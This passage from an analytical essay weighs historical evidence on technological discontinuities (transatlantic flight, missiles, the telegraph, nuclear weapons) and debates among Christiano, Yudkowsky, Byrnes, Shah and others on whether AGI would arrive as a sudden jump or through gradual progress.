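However, the length of each wait depends heavily on the starting date chosen. Sempere dates aviation's big jump to the Wright brothers in 1902, giving it a wait of 152 years. Supporters of the maturity argument see the Wright brothers' work as a typical early jump, because it came at the beginning of the aeroplane's history. Sempere treats it as a late jump, because people had been trying to fly since ancient times. The two sides agree on what happened but disagree about whether the technology is the aeroplane or human flight.

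Starting in 1750 is arbitrary. Petroleum's wait of 100 years means only that its jump came in 1850. When Sempere instead counted from the first mention of each technology and included printing, the average wait was 1,055 years. Because the mean can change twelvefold with such choices, it is not a good estimate of the age at which technologies jump.

The waits also cannot show whether the chance of a jump falls as a technology ages, because they include only the first big jump in each technology, and only technologies that had one. If the chance were the same every year and the average wait were 88 years, about three of the 11 jumps would come in the first 30 years. Sempere found one, but with so few cases the difference could easily be luck. To test premise 1, someone would need to follow technologies that never jumped as well as those that did, and choose the start dates without knowing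 when the jumps came.

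## How a new kind of device can cause a jump in an old field

Eight of the ten large jumps in AI Impacts' survey came from new kinds of device used for old activities, but many other new kinds of device arrived without a jump. Whether a new device causes a jump depends largely on how good it is when it first competes with the established one. A device that competes from the start, while it is still worse, usually overtakes the established one by a small margin, but a device that is kept out of the competition until it is much better causes a jump.

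### Overtaking from below

Suppose an established device scores 100 on some broad measure and gains 1 point a year, while a new kind of device starts at 50 and gains 5 points a year. After 12 years the old device is at 112 and the new one at 110, so the old device still holds the record. A year later the new device reaches 115 and sets the record. The record has risen by 3 points in a year, which puts it only two years ahead of the old device's trend.

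From then on, the record rises by 5 points a year instead of 1. Ten years after the new device took the lead, the record is at a level the old trend would have reached 42 years later. No single advance came more than four years early, so the rate changed without a jump.

Jet cars roughly followed this pattern. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, observes that jet engines seem capable of much higher speeds than piston engines, but the first jet cars to beat piston-engined ones were not much faster. Jet cars then kept improving, and land speed records began to rise about ninety times as fast as before. She guesses that people introduce a new technology as soon as it works at all, rather than waiting until it works well. However, two early jet cars, though not the first one, count as moderate jumps when AI Impacts splits the record into separate trend lines.

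In an online exchange about sudden progress in AI, one commenter argued that the first version of a qualitatively new idea is probably only slightly better than the best existing product, because turning an idea into a product takes a lot of detailed work. New ideas therefore often change the rate of progress more than they immediately improve the best performance. A second commenter thought that most new ideas start out worse than what they later replace, and gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. People may ignore a new device in a small field until it takes the lead, but in a large field they usually invest heavily before then, so a forecaster can compare how fast the old and new devices are improving and estimate when the new one will overtake.

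A third commenter doubted that new ideas usually change even the rate of progress. Chip designers, for instance, have kept Moore's law going with a series of new techniques, each of which worked only for a while. None of the three commenters counted cases, so they explained how a new idea could arrive without causing a jump but not how often that happens.

### When a threshold hides steady progress

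Now suppose the new device in the example has to meet some other requirement before its scores count towards the record, and this takes 30 years. It improves at the same speed as before. When it qualifies, it scores 200, and the previous year's record is 129. The record jumps by 71 points, which puts it 70 years ahead of the trend, even though the device never improved by more than 5 points in a year.

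Something like this happened with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the plane could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could not fly even a quarter of a mile, and the crossing required a flight of about 1,600 miles.

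Aeroplanes were getting faster for years before they had the range to cross the Atlantic. By 1913 the aeroplane speed record was 127 miles per hour. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in June 1919, they averaged 106 knots, or 122 miles per hour. The transatlantic speed record therefore rose by 16 years' worth of progress in aeroplane speed at once, which AI Impacts measures as a jump of 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

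The First World War may have made the jump larger. The Daily Mail, a British newspaper, had offered a large prize for the first crossing but suspended it until the war ended. Aircraft kept improving in the meantime, and Alcock and Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber.

The shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner in regular service, and the record rose in many small steps. Later, when aeroplanes held the record and fewer people seemed to be pursuing it, progress was less smooth. AI Impacts treats this contrast as weak evidence that jumps are more common on measures that receive less attention. But aeroplanes overtook liners by a wide margin despite the effort that had gone into liners. Heavy investment in an established device may smooth that device's progress without preventing a jump when a new kind of device replaces it.

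Intercontinental missiles had to meet a stricter threshold. An early aeroplane could have crossed the Atlantic slowly if it had carried enough fuel, but a slow ballistic missile cannot cross at all. Its engines fire only at the start of the flight, and after that it coasts like a thrown ball. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest distance it can travel is:

Range = (launch speed)² ÷ g

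Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Doubling the speed quadruples the range. Grace calculates that a missile needs a ground speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic by the shortest route, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s.

The Soviet R-7, which made the first successful long-range test in 1957, probably travelled at about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' best estimate is that the missile was about 500 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts isn't sure of the exact speed, but any speed of 2,314 knots or more would have put the missile at least a century ahead, and at a lower speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

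Grace points out that the physics alone did not make a jump inevitable. If aircraft had improved as quickly as rockets, they might have reached similar speeds before a missile could cross the ocean. The jump happened because rockets improved faster than aircraft and were already much faster by the time they could cross the ocean and affect the transatlantic record.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable is a related case, because a cable carries no messages until it spans the ocean. Telegraphs already worked on land, and a cable had connected England with France since 1851. On one failed attempt to cross the Atlantic, engineers laid more than a thousand miles of cable before it broke and they lost the end at sea.

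The telegraph's advantage over ships depended on the length of the message. The first working cable, in 1858, took about 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, while a ship took more than a week to carry a message of any length. A ship would have been faster for a text of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* somewhat arbitrarily uses a message of 140 characters, and on that measure the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend.

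The jump also depends on looking only at the Atlantic. AI Impacts expected this restriction to make jumps more likely, because it leaves out methods that worked only on land or over short distances. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) reports no jump of even ten years in a combined measure of information and distance. (AI Impacts has since found errors in this work but thinks the conclusion probably still holds.) Telecommunications as a whole improved fairly smoothly, even though the change was abrupt for people who needed to send short messages across the ocean.

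### When a new principle has no weak version

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a device that was far better than its predecessors from the beginning. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half as powerful, weight for weight, as TNT to roughly twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump in explosive power mainly to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace estimates that nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times more energy per kilogram than chemical reactions. Very few energy sources fall between the two. The weakest nuclear source she lists stores about four thousand times as much energy as the strongest chemical one.

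But a better source of energy does not guarantee a jump, as the jet cars show. Grace argues that nuclear weapons made a jump because of how nuclear explosions work. In her view, the first ones could not realistically have used their fuel so badly that they were no better than TNT, and then improved. When an atomic nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If there is too little material, or if it is too loosely contained, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. She thinks that even if people had put a little effort into nuclear weapons every year for centuries, they would have gone suddenly from having none to having powerful ones.

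One reader objected that weak nuclear weapons do exist. A bomb made from low-grade plutonium can blow itself apart before it releases most of its energy, and the American Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon, could explode with the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. Another reader answered that weapons should be compared by explosive power per pound. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 50 pounds, so it was roughly 400 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

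The second reader also suggested that a weak version makes no practical difference if it costs as much as a strong one, which seems to be the better way to state the condition. A weak bomb may have been physically possible in 1945, but it would still have used scarce uranium or plutonium, and the United States had little reason to build one first.

The jump in power by weight did not clearly make explosions cheaper. The table gives AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars.

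| Explosive | Cost of the energy in a ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear weapon, 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Nuclear weapon, 1946, including a share of development costs | $111,000 |

These numbers are rough. The figures for conventional explosives cover only the explosive material, while those for nuclear weapons cover more than that. But a gain in value for money anywhere near 4,500-fold would probably be visible even in poor data.

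AI Impacts gives a general reason to expect that a technology's performance can jump without a jump in value for money. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets reached 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first to succeed would sell a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed would jump but value for money would not.

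This explanation fits nuclear weapons poorly because it requires people to know about the threshold in advance. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, notes that only a few years before the first bombs, even physicists did not generally think they were possible. Nobody had been waiting for them to become affordable. She suggests elsewhere that the United States could have built them much more cheaply but paid extra to get them sooner. The project tried several uranium enrichment methods at once, which accounted for about half its cost.

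Energy per dollar may also be too narrow a measure of cost. One aircraft could deliver a nuclear weapon, while an equivalent attack with ordinary bombs needed many aircraft and crews, which seem to have cost far more than the bombs. Grace generally expects smoother progress on measures that people care about more, but she acknowledges that nuclear weapons could be an exception once delivery costs are included.

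### Could AGI start high?

Some people expect AGI to resemble nuclear weapons in this respect and "start high" on some important ability. AI Impacts lists three reasons why this might be especially likely for AGI:

- AGI will be so unlike earlier inventions that it may bring abilities on which nobody has made any progress before.
- Fully developed AGI would be extremely powerful, so even the most basic version might be powerful too.
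- There may be no such thing as a working but low-quality AGI, just as half a word processor is not a useful product.

AI Impacts says it doesn't understand the third reason well, and it thinks humans are evidence against that reason. If the best possible AGI would be much smarter than a person, then people are already general intelligences that work despite being far from the best possible.

Its main reply is still that an important new ability would cause a jump in some older, broader measure, and that such jumps are rare. The historical cases support the first claim. Aeroplanes could do something no ship could, and their arrival caused a clear jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

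The second part is less secure. AI Impacts wrote the reply when it had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years. Its later survey found 63 events that caused such a jump, and Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Many of those jumps were not robust, and AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But the larger count makes it harder to dismiss starting high just because jumps are rare.

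Even if the reply is right, steady progress on a broad measure may give little warning of a jump. Liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years before aeroplanes crossed the Atlantic four times as fast. Someone who looked only at the transatlantic speed record in 1918 would have seen no sign of this.

AI Impacts says it would find the starting-high argument more convincing if someone produced any of three things. One is a technology that started high in an interesting way without causing a jump in any broader measure. Nuclear weapons come close but do not qualify. A forecaster who tracked only explosive energy per dollar could have missed their importance, but they also caused a jump in power by weight, which was already a recognised measure.

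Evidence that valuable technologies have usually started high would also weaken the reply. The survey can't provide it, because it leaves out moves from zero and began with cases suspected of being jumps. A better test would compare the first working version of each technology that later became important with whatever people were using at the time. The third thing that would change AI Impacts' mind is a better argument that AGI in particular will start high.

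AI's uneven skills might cause a jump similar to the one the aeroplane caused. To replace a human driver, a car must be good enough at every part of driving. By the time it is, it may be far better than people at some parts, such as noticing bicycles. When such cars become common, bicycle safety might improve suddenly, even though their ability to detect bicycles will have been improving for years.

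AI Impacts answers that machines usually help people before they replace them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't cause a sudden improvement in navigation. But it concedes that some machine skills are hard for people to use before the machine can do the whole job. For example, a human driver can't easily benefit from the fast reactions of a computer that steers badly. The size of the jump depends on how many of a machine's strengths are useless until its last serious weakness is fixed.

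### What a forecaster could see in advance

A late key innovation is likely to cause a jump when the new device can eventually far outperform the old one and something keeps weaker versions of the new device from competing. Slow progress in the old device makes the jump larger when measured in years of earlier progress. The table shows what kept weaker versions out in each case and what evidence was available beforehand.

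| New device | Why weaker versions did not compete | Evidence available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic aeroplane | They lacked the range | Rising records for speed and distance |
| Intercontinental missile | A slow missile cannot cross an ocean | Rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds |
| Transatlantic telegraph | An incomplete cable carries nothing | Working telegraphs on land and under the English Channel |
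| Nuclear weapon | A weak bomb was impossible or not worth building | The physics of nuclear fission, from about 1939 |

The aeroplane's jump was the easiest to anticipate. By mid-1914, the speed record was about 135 miles per hour, more than four times the speed of the fastest liner, and a German pilot had flown about 1,180 miles without landing. A careful observer could have expected aeroplanes to cross the Atlantic fairly soon, and much faster than ships. Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile jump in a similar way, by working out the speed needed for intercontinental range and watching rockets approach it.

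Forecasting the date would have been harder. A war delayed the transatlantic flight, and eight years passed between the first telegraph cable and its replacement, mostly because the project lacked support. Important thresholds are also easier to recognise after a device has crossed them. All four cases are known jumps, so we can't tell from them how often a promising device approached a similar threshold and failed, or crossed it with little effect.

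Nuclear weapons came with much less warning. The first one exploded about six years after physicists began to take the idea seriously, and the work was secret for most of that time. The evidence that mattered was in nuclear physics, and the earlier history of explosives, going back to gunpowder, showed no trend toward a weapon thousands of times more powerful.

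## Whether AGI would be a late improvement or a new beginning

Most of the large jumps in AI Impacts' survey came from new kinds of device, so the argument depends heavily on premise 3, the claim that AGI will come as an improvement to existing AI. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this claim at length online in 2021. Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, noticed that the other two both compared AI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane but disagreed about which event in AI corresponds to its first flight.

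### What the first flight stands for

Yudkowsky compares the arrival of AGI to the flight at Kitty Hawk in 1903. Christiano thinks the counterpart to that flight is something like AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and that AGI will be more like the aircraft of later decades, which changed travel only after a great deal of investment.

| Aviation | AI, for Yudkowsky | AI, for Christiano |
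|---|---|---|
| Travel before 1903 | All AI before AGI | AI before deep learning took off |
| The first flight | AGI | AlexNet or something similar |
| Later aircraft | Whatever follows AGI | Deep learning since then, up to and including AGI |

Both men can accept premise 1. Christiano doesn't deny that the Wright brothers suddenly did something nobody had done before. But Cotra explained that Christiano expects smooth progress only on measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, which the first flight didn't change. The brothers set a record for powered flight, which hardly anyone was pursuing. Christiano thinks AI has already had its equivalent of that flight, and that it also had little immediate impact.

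Christiano has limited confidence in this, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This test measures economic growth, not a jump to AGI, so either a fast takeoff or such a jump could happen without the other.

Yudkowsky thinks the earlier history of travel would have been little help in predicting the first flight. People can now fit that flight into a grand story about transport, but he doubts that anyone at the time could have predicted much by looking for the industries that would lead up to it. He expects AGI to be similar. Earlier AI systems may well exist and make money, but he thinks AGI need not be the culmination of their development.

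Cotra questioned whether he was being consistent. He seemed open to the idea that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, and if so, she thought, he should be more open to AGI arriving through steady work on existing methods. He answered that the Wright brothers built something new without needing completely different materials from those in earlier vehicles. By the same reasoning, AGI might run on the same chips as today's AI and use most of the same training methods, yet still begin a separate line of development. If so, listing the components that AGI shares with its predecessors would do little to support premise 3.

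He had made a related point in his reply to Christiano's essay. According to Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he rejected the idea that a system with 19 of the 20 key insights behind a later one must have 95% of its ability. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, added only a little to existing AI technology if one counts the parts, but it broke the trend in how well machines played the board game Go. He also pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. (They were mostly gliders, which did fly, but without an engine.)

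These examples show that small technical differences can have large effects, which is all Yudkowsky claimed, but they don't show how often this happens. His colleague Rob Bensinger thought the quality of a first version depends mostly on the physical properties of the technology. He disagreed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already doing on a smaller scale what human brains do, but he could understand how someone who had studied it might conclude that. If that conclusion is right, premise 3 is probably true, and the evidence for it comes from studying AI and brains.

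### Whether general intelligence is simple

The "one algorithm" argument holds that intelligence may be simple enough to discover in a few steps. AI Impacts is unpersuaded, because society has invented many simple things and jumps in progress have still been rare. One might reply that no earlier invention was as simple and valuable as intelligence, but AI Impacts would want a stronger reason to think intelligence is such an exception.

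This conclusion would change if there were both a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps, which earlier searches overlooked. Nobody seems to have tested the second point by sorting past inventions by simplicity. Doing so fairly would be hard, because a good idea often looks simple once someone has explained it.

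People most often cite human evolution as evidence that a small change can bring general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's account of Yudkowsky's view compares two steps in evolution, from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans. Each step roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first changed little, but the second was followed by language, mathematics and spaceships. Natural selection had favoured brains that were better at making stone tools and outwitting other people, and those brains could also design nuclear power plants.

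Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so it could leave a simple improvement in these abilities unused for a very long time. Because AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, they would probably adopt such an improvement as soon as they could. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales soar when the company finally sets one up, but only because its managers had neglected something obvious.

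AI Impacts adds that human success may owe more to groups than to individuals, since language lets people share what they learn. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI risk, described the disagreement in a later discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published. He said one side thinks evolution happened to produce the core of general reasoning, while the other thinks brains developed enough for people to accumulate culture, which explains the rest of human success.

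Yudkowsky grants that progress may look different when people are aiming for generality, but he thinks the human case still shows that a modest change to a brain can open up many new subjects at once. He seems right that this is possible, but the human case is much weaker evidence about whether AI developers will come across such a change in a single step, because nobody knows what the change was or whether existing AI systems already have part of it.

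### Byrnes's undiscovered approach

Steven Byrnes (2025) gives a detailed version of the late-innovation reply in *Foom & Doom 1*. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in AI's abilities.) Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, believes that language models will never become AGI, even with more data and better training. He thinks AGI should be able to, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects somebody to build AGI by discovering, or copying from the brain, a learning method he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

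Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning system, with about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small. Yet people with this one design have taken up farming, physics and business without anybody redesigning their brains each time. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but Byrnes notes that a complete and correct one would let programmers write a simulation with human abilities, and nobody has come close to writing one.

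In *Foom & Doom 2*, the other half of the series, Byrnes expects a change much bigger than the one from recurrent neural networks to transformers. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time, while transformers, the design behind today's language models, can process many words at once. The maturity of language models would be little evidence of how fast a very different learning method would improve. Someone who regards all machine learning as a single technology could still call Byrnes's new method a late improvement to it, but that would make premise 3 true only in name.

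Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, though he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that carries a million-dollar prize. The fact that it has gone unsolved for so long doesn't prove that any solution must be long and complicated. This fairly answers Christiano's argument that crowded fields leave few easy gains, but it holds only if the missing idea is hard to find. It is no reason to expect anyone to find the idea soon, and Byrnes himself guessed "probably 5 to 25 years".

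### How abruptly a new approach would arrive

Byrnes thinks a new approach to AI is unlikely to start out weak and overtake language models by a small margin. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at almost everything, would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He says the forecast *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years. He thinks the step would take two years at most, and that one training run might be enough.

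Byrnes explains this by a difference in how the systems learn. Language models imitate human writing, so they pick up a lot of human knowledge early on. A brain-like system would have to work most things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the research would therefore come before the system showed much sign of general intelligence. Once it could reach human understanding on its own, he thinks, little would stop it from going further.

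Partly because language models have been so successful, the new approach would attract little money or attention until it could do something they couldn't. By then, if Byrnes is right, it would be close to superintelligence. Early aeroplanes similarly improved for years without affecting the transatlantic speed record.

Byrnes anticipates a Christiano-style objection that advantages such as speed and easy copying could make up for a new kind of AI's weaknesses before it reaches human level, giving people a long series of useful but imperfect systems. He replies that gradual progress would require an obstacle that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that obstacle would be.

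A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that an early version of a new approach to AI might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to match the best experts. Researchers would take a while to close that gap, but developers could run the inefficient version in a large data centre in the meantime. The commenter expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody will have used a much larger cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research. Developers might also combine the new approach with language models, so that its early gains would appear as part of existing trends.

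The commenter also doubts that AlphaZero supports Byrnes. Programs took many years to go from ordinary human to superhuman play in both chess and Go. The commenter estimates that even systems like AlphaZero need 30 to 300 times as much computing power to play far better than the best human as they need to play at a skilled human's level.

Inefficient early versions are a plausible reason for gradual progress, especially now that companies own so many powerful chips. But the same chips could make a jump larger if the first version that works well is already efficient. Byrnes expects it to need about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022. The disagreement depends on whether researchers find the main idea long before they learn to use it efficiently. We can't infer the order in which people would make these discoveries from the brain, because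 evolution refined it.

### What researchers expect of current methods

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, Byrnes withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines keep getting better at chess without matching people at everything else. He said he had never had a strong opinion about how far language models would get, but that their current abilities would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess. He still expects them to struggle more as tasks get further from their training data.

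Byrnes's host, Liron Shapira, drew a different lesson from the same progress. He thought AI was on course to surpass the human brain steadily, and the latest systems did not feel fundamentally different to him from early versions of ChatGPT. Shapira, a software engineer, had largely stopped reading his own code because it was quicker to ask an AI to change it. He is one enthusiastic user, but Byrnes believes most specialists share his general view. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

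Some prominent researchers share Byrnes's doubts about language models but not necessarily his expectation of a sudden breakthrough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, does not think language models can lead to human-level intelligence. His view supports the claim that something important is missing, but it does not by itself show that the missing part will arrive all at once, or that it will start a new technology rather than become another component of the present one.

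In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents were also sceptical, answering that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

The survey's wording covered all current approaches, although The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented the result as being about language models. The survey accompanied the work of a panel of 24 researchers, who met between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to The Decoder, the panel found that current systems had trouble with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked the kind of memory that people have for past events.

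The 76% figure is weaker support for the late-innovation reply than it first appears, because the question was about scaling, and AI developers do much more than scale. Someone could think that extra data and computing power will not be enough, and still expect AGI to come from several modest new ideas that fit into existing systems. That person would answer "unlikely" while accepting premise 3. A better question would be whether AGI will need an idea as different from today's methods as deep learning was from the methods before it.

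The difference from Byrnes's 95% may also be due more to who was in each group than to the evidence. The AAAI respondents were mostly academics, many of whom presumably work on other approaches to AI, while people who worry about AI safety may have entered the field because they expect current methods to go far. The survey was also done before the improvements that surprised Byrnes, so it is a poor guide to what its respondents would say now.

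### Shulman's coincidence

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, raised a different objection to the idea that AGI would be a new beginning in the discussion with Christiano and colleagues. He thinks AI speeding up its own development could make progress extremely fast without any unusual discovery. He said that someone who also expects a huge algorithmic leap, with no weaker versions before it, is adding a "separate, additional miracle" at exactly the same time.

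Suppose a leap of this size has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, regardless of what else is happening. The chance of one in a particular two-year period is then about 2%. If AI's feedback loop was going to take off in those two years anyway, a forecaster should be reluctant to predict a leap in the same period.

Shulman also expected continuity because, he argued, when thousands or millions of people contribute to a technology, their separate ideas tend to average out, and this has been true of computer science too. He added that AI systems had learned a great deal of mathematics and language while their networks were still far smaller than human brains, and that in many fields they had taken decades to pass human ability. He accepted that a milestone is somewhat more likely to fall during an unusually large advance, such as the move to training neural networks on graphics chips,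 but he thought most milestones would fall outside such advances.

His coincidence argument works well against someone who thinks existing methods are about to produce a feedback loop and a great discovery will happen to come at the same time. It is less effective against Byrnes, who thinks the same discovery will make AI very good at AI research and at everything else. In that case the leap and the feedback loop have a common cause, so their arriving together is not a coincidence. The argument therefore relies partly on premise 3, because it assumes that AI could reach the feedback loop without the leap.

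Recent trends in AI may not clearly show which side is right. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether more than a certain number of performance measures would break from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted they could agree on terms. He also expected trends on standard tests to continue in the short run, partly because developers work to improve their scores on those tests. Smooth progress before AGI is therefore weaker evidence against his view than it might seem, although it doesn't support his expectation of an abrupt change either.

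### Whether bridges and ships bear on AGI

Bensinger questioned whether the history of other technologies is relevant at all. He imagined two universes, one with an efficient algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning that researchers could soon discover, and one without. He saw no reason why ships or bridges should have improved more abruptly in the first universe. Yudkowsky agreed, and compared using such records to using the heights at which animals fly to calculate, near the dawn of humanity, how surprising it would be for a species to leave the atmosphere.

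Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended using a base rate in the later discussion with Christiano and colleagues. If it is very rare, across many fields, for a newly discovered fact to have a large and immediate effect, there might be a common reason that nobody has identified, though the fields could also be unrelated. Until we learn more, Shah thinks we should expect that reason to apply to AI as well.

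Shah gave the example of Alice, about whom we know only that she has a home in the United States. If a random sentence generator produces the claim that she keeps a fake skeleton there, we should probably give that claim less than a 10% chance, even though our only evidence is about other people. If we then learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, we should raise the figure a lot. Shah starts with a chance of about 5% that AI will be an exception to gradual progress, and he has not yet learned anything about AI comparable to the haunted house.

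Bensinger thought we had. In his counterexample, an alien tells people in 1800 that completely new physics will one day let them build a bomb that could destroy a city. To estimate how much more damage the bomb might do, he would try to work out the physics and almost entirely ignore the history of boats and buildings. He added that someone inside a bookshop should not worry that most shops don't sell books. AGI would be another general intelligence, and the first kind, humans, has already taken over the world.

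If one technology in twenty had been exceptional in the relevant way, Shah would still have started from about 5% in 1800, but he agreed that news of "totally new physics" should change the estimate. He saw no equivalent in AI. He thought that the human brain is not a different kind of thing from existing neural networks, and that human-level intelligence is no more obviously a special threshold than a bridge length of ten metres. By the end he accepted much of Bensinger's reasoning and thought the main question was whether AGI would involve anything like new physics. He guessed that it would not, especially if AGI comes soon.

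So the exchange about base rates ended as a disagreement about premise 3. Shah's remark about timing makes sense, because if AGI arrives soon, there is little time to discover and develop a new approach. Someone who expects AGI in three years should probably think a new beginning is less likely than someone who expects it in thirty.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, suggested a middle position. He found it fairly convincing that we can learn little about intelligence itself from facts about bridges. But he thought the history of technology, as a record of human effort, might show that great leaps of insight are rare. If so, and if AGI can be reached with or without such a leap, people are more likely to get there without one. The record could also correct a habit of exaggerating how much new technologies differ from old ones. Bensinger replied that neither point would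 have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the power of a nuclear bomb.

He is right about the bomb's power, but the maturity argument doesn't require an estimate of how powerful AI will eventually become. As Cotra pointed out, the historical survey is about how often one innovation greatly improves something that many people are already trying to improve. Bridges and AI are comparable in this respect as long as many people are trying to improve both. The survey is useful here, but more so if AGI is a late improvement, because we can't use it to estimate how often a new beginning brings a jump.

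### Combining the two possibilities

A forecaster who is unsure about premise 3 can estimate the chance of a jump under each possibility and then weight the results. Suppose that a jump has a 40% chance if AGI is a new beginning and a 5% chance if it is a late improvement. If p is the probability of a new beginning, then:

Chance of a jump = p × 40% + (1 − p) × 5%

With p at 0.3, this gives 12% + 3.5% = 15.5%. With p at 0.8, it gives 32% + 1% = 33%. These inputs are invented to show how the calculation works, and none comes from the survey or from anyone quoted here. The last column of the table shows the results if a new beginning has only a 10% chance of bringing a jump.

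| Probability of a new beginning | Chance of a jump, if a new beginning brings one 40% of the time | Chance of a jump, if a new beginning brings one 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 15.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 9% |

A proponent of the late-innovation reply therefore has to do more than win the argument about premise 3. If new approaches nearly always start weak and improve in public, even near certainty that AGI will be a new beginning makes a jump only slightly more likely. Byrnes has to be right both that AGI will come from an undiscovered method and that this method will improve very quickly once it starts to work.

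The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AGI will combine a language model with one important new component. A forecaster could add this as a third case, with a chance of a jump between those of the other two.

Even people who think a new beginning is unlikely should take it seriously as a source of jumps. In the example with p at 0.3, it accounts for 12 of the 15.5 percentage points in the chance of a jump, or about 77%. If a jump did occur, a forecaster who watched only the leading language models would probably have missed the work that led to it.

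## What AI's record up to 2026 shows

AI's history provides a test of both sides of the argument, because it shows how well the field fits the usual marks of maturity and whether its biggest ideas have caused jumps.

### AI on the marks of maturity

In 2026 AI looks mature on some marks and young on others.

| Mark | AI in 2026 | Does it suggest maturity? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | About 70 years for the field, 9 for the transformer, 2 for reasoning models | Depends on what counts as the technology |
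| Accumulated research effort | Very large, but most of it recent | Partly |
| Settled design | One basic network design, with changing ways of training it | Yes for the network, no for the training |
| Slowing improvement | Faster since 2024 | No |
| Closeness to a physical limit | No known limit on ability, but limits on some components | No |

*AI Generations* (2025) traces the field to the 1950s and identifies a lack of new algorithms as the main constraint on AI in the early decades, with data and computing power secondary. But the transformer dates only from 2017, and the first reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before they answer, from 2024.

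According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, though not all of it is for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates more closely tied to research, in which staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025 and the total supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort triples every year, two thirds of all the effort ever spent falls in the latest year, so a field can accumulate a vast total in only a few years.

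Growth this fast should keep jumps small, measured in years of progress. In the simple search model with exponentially distributed improvements, if the total number of attempts triples every year, an average step is worth about 0.9 years of progress. Only about one step in 59,000 would be worth ten years or more.

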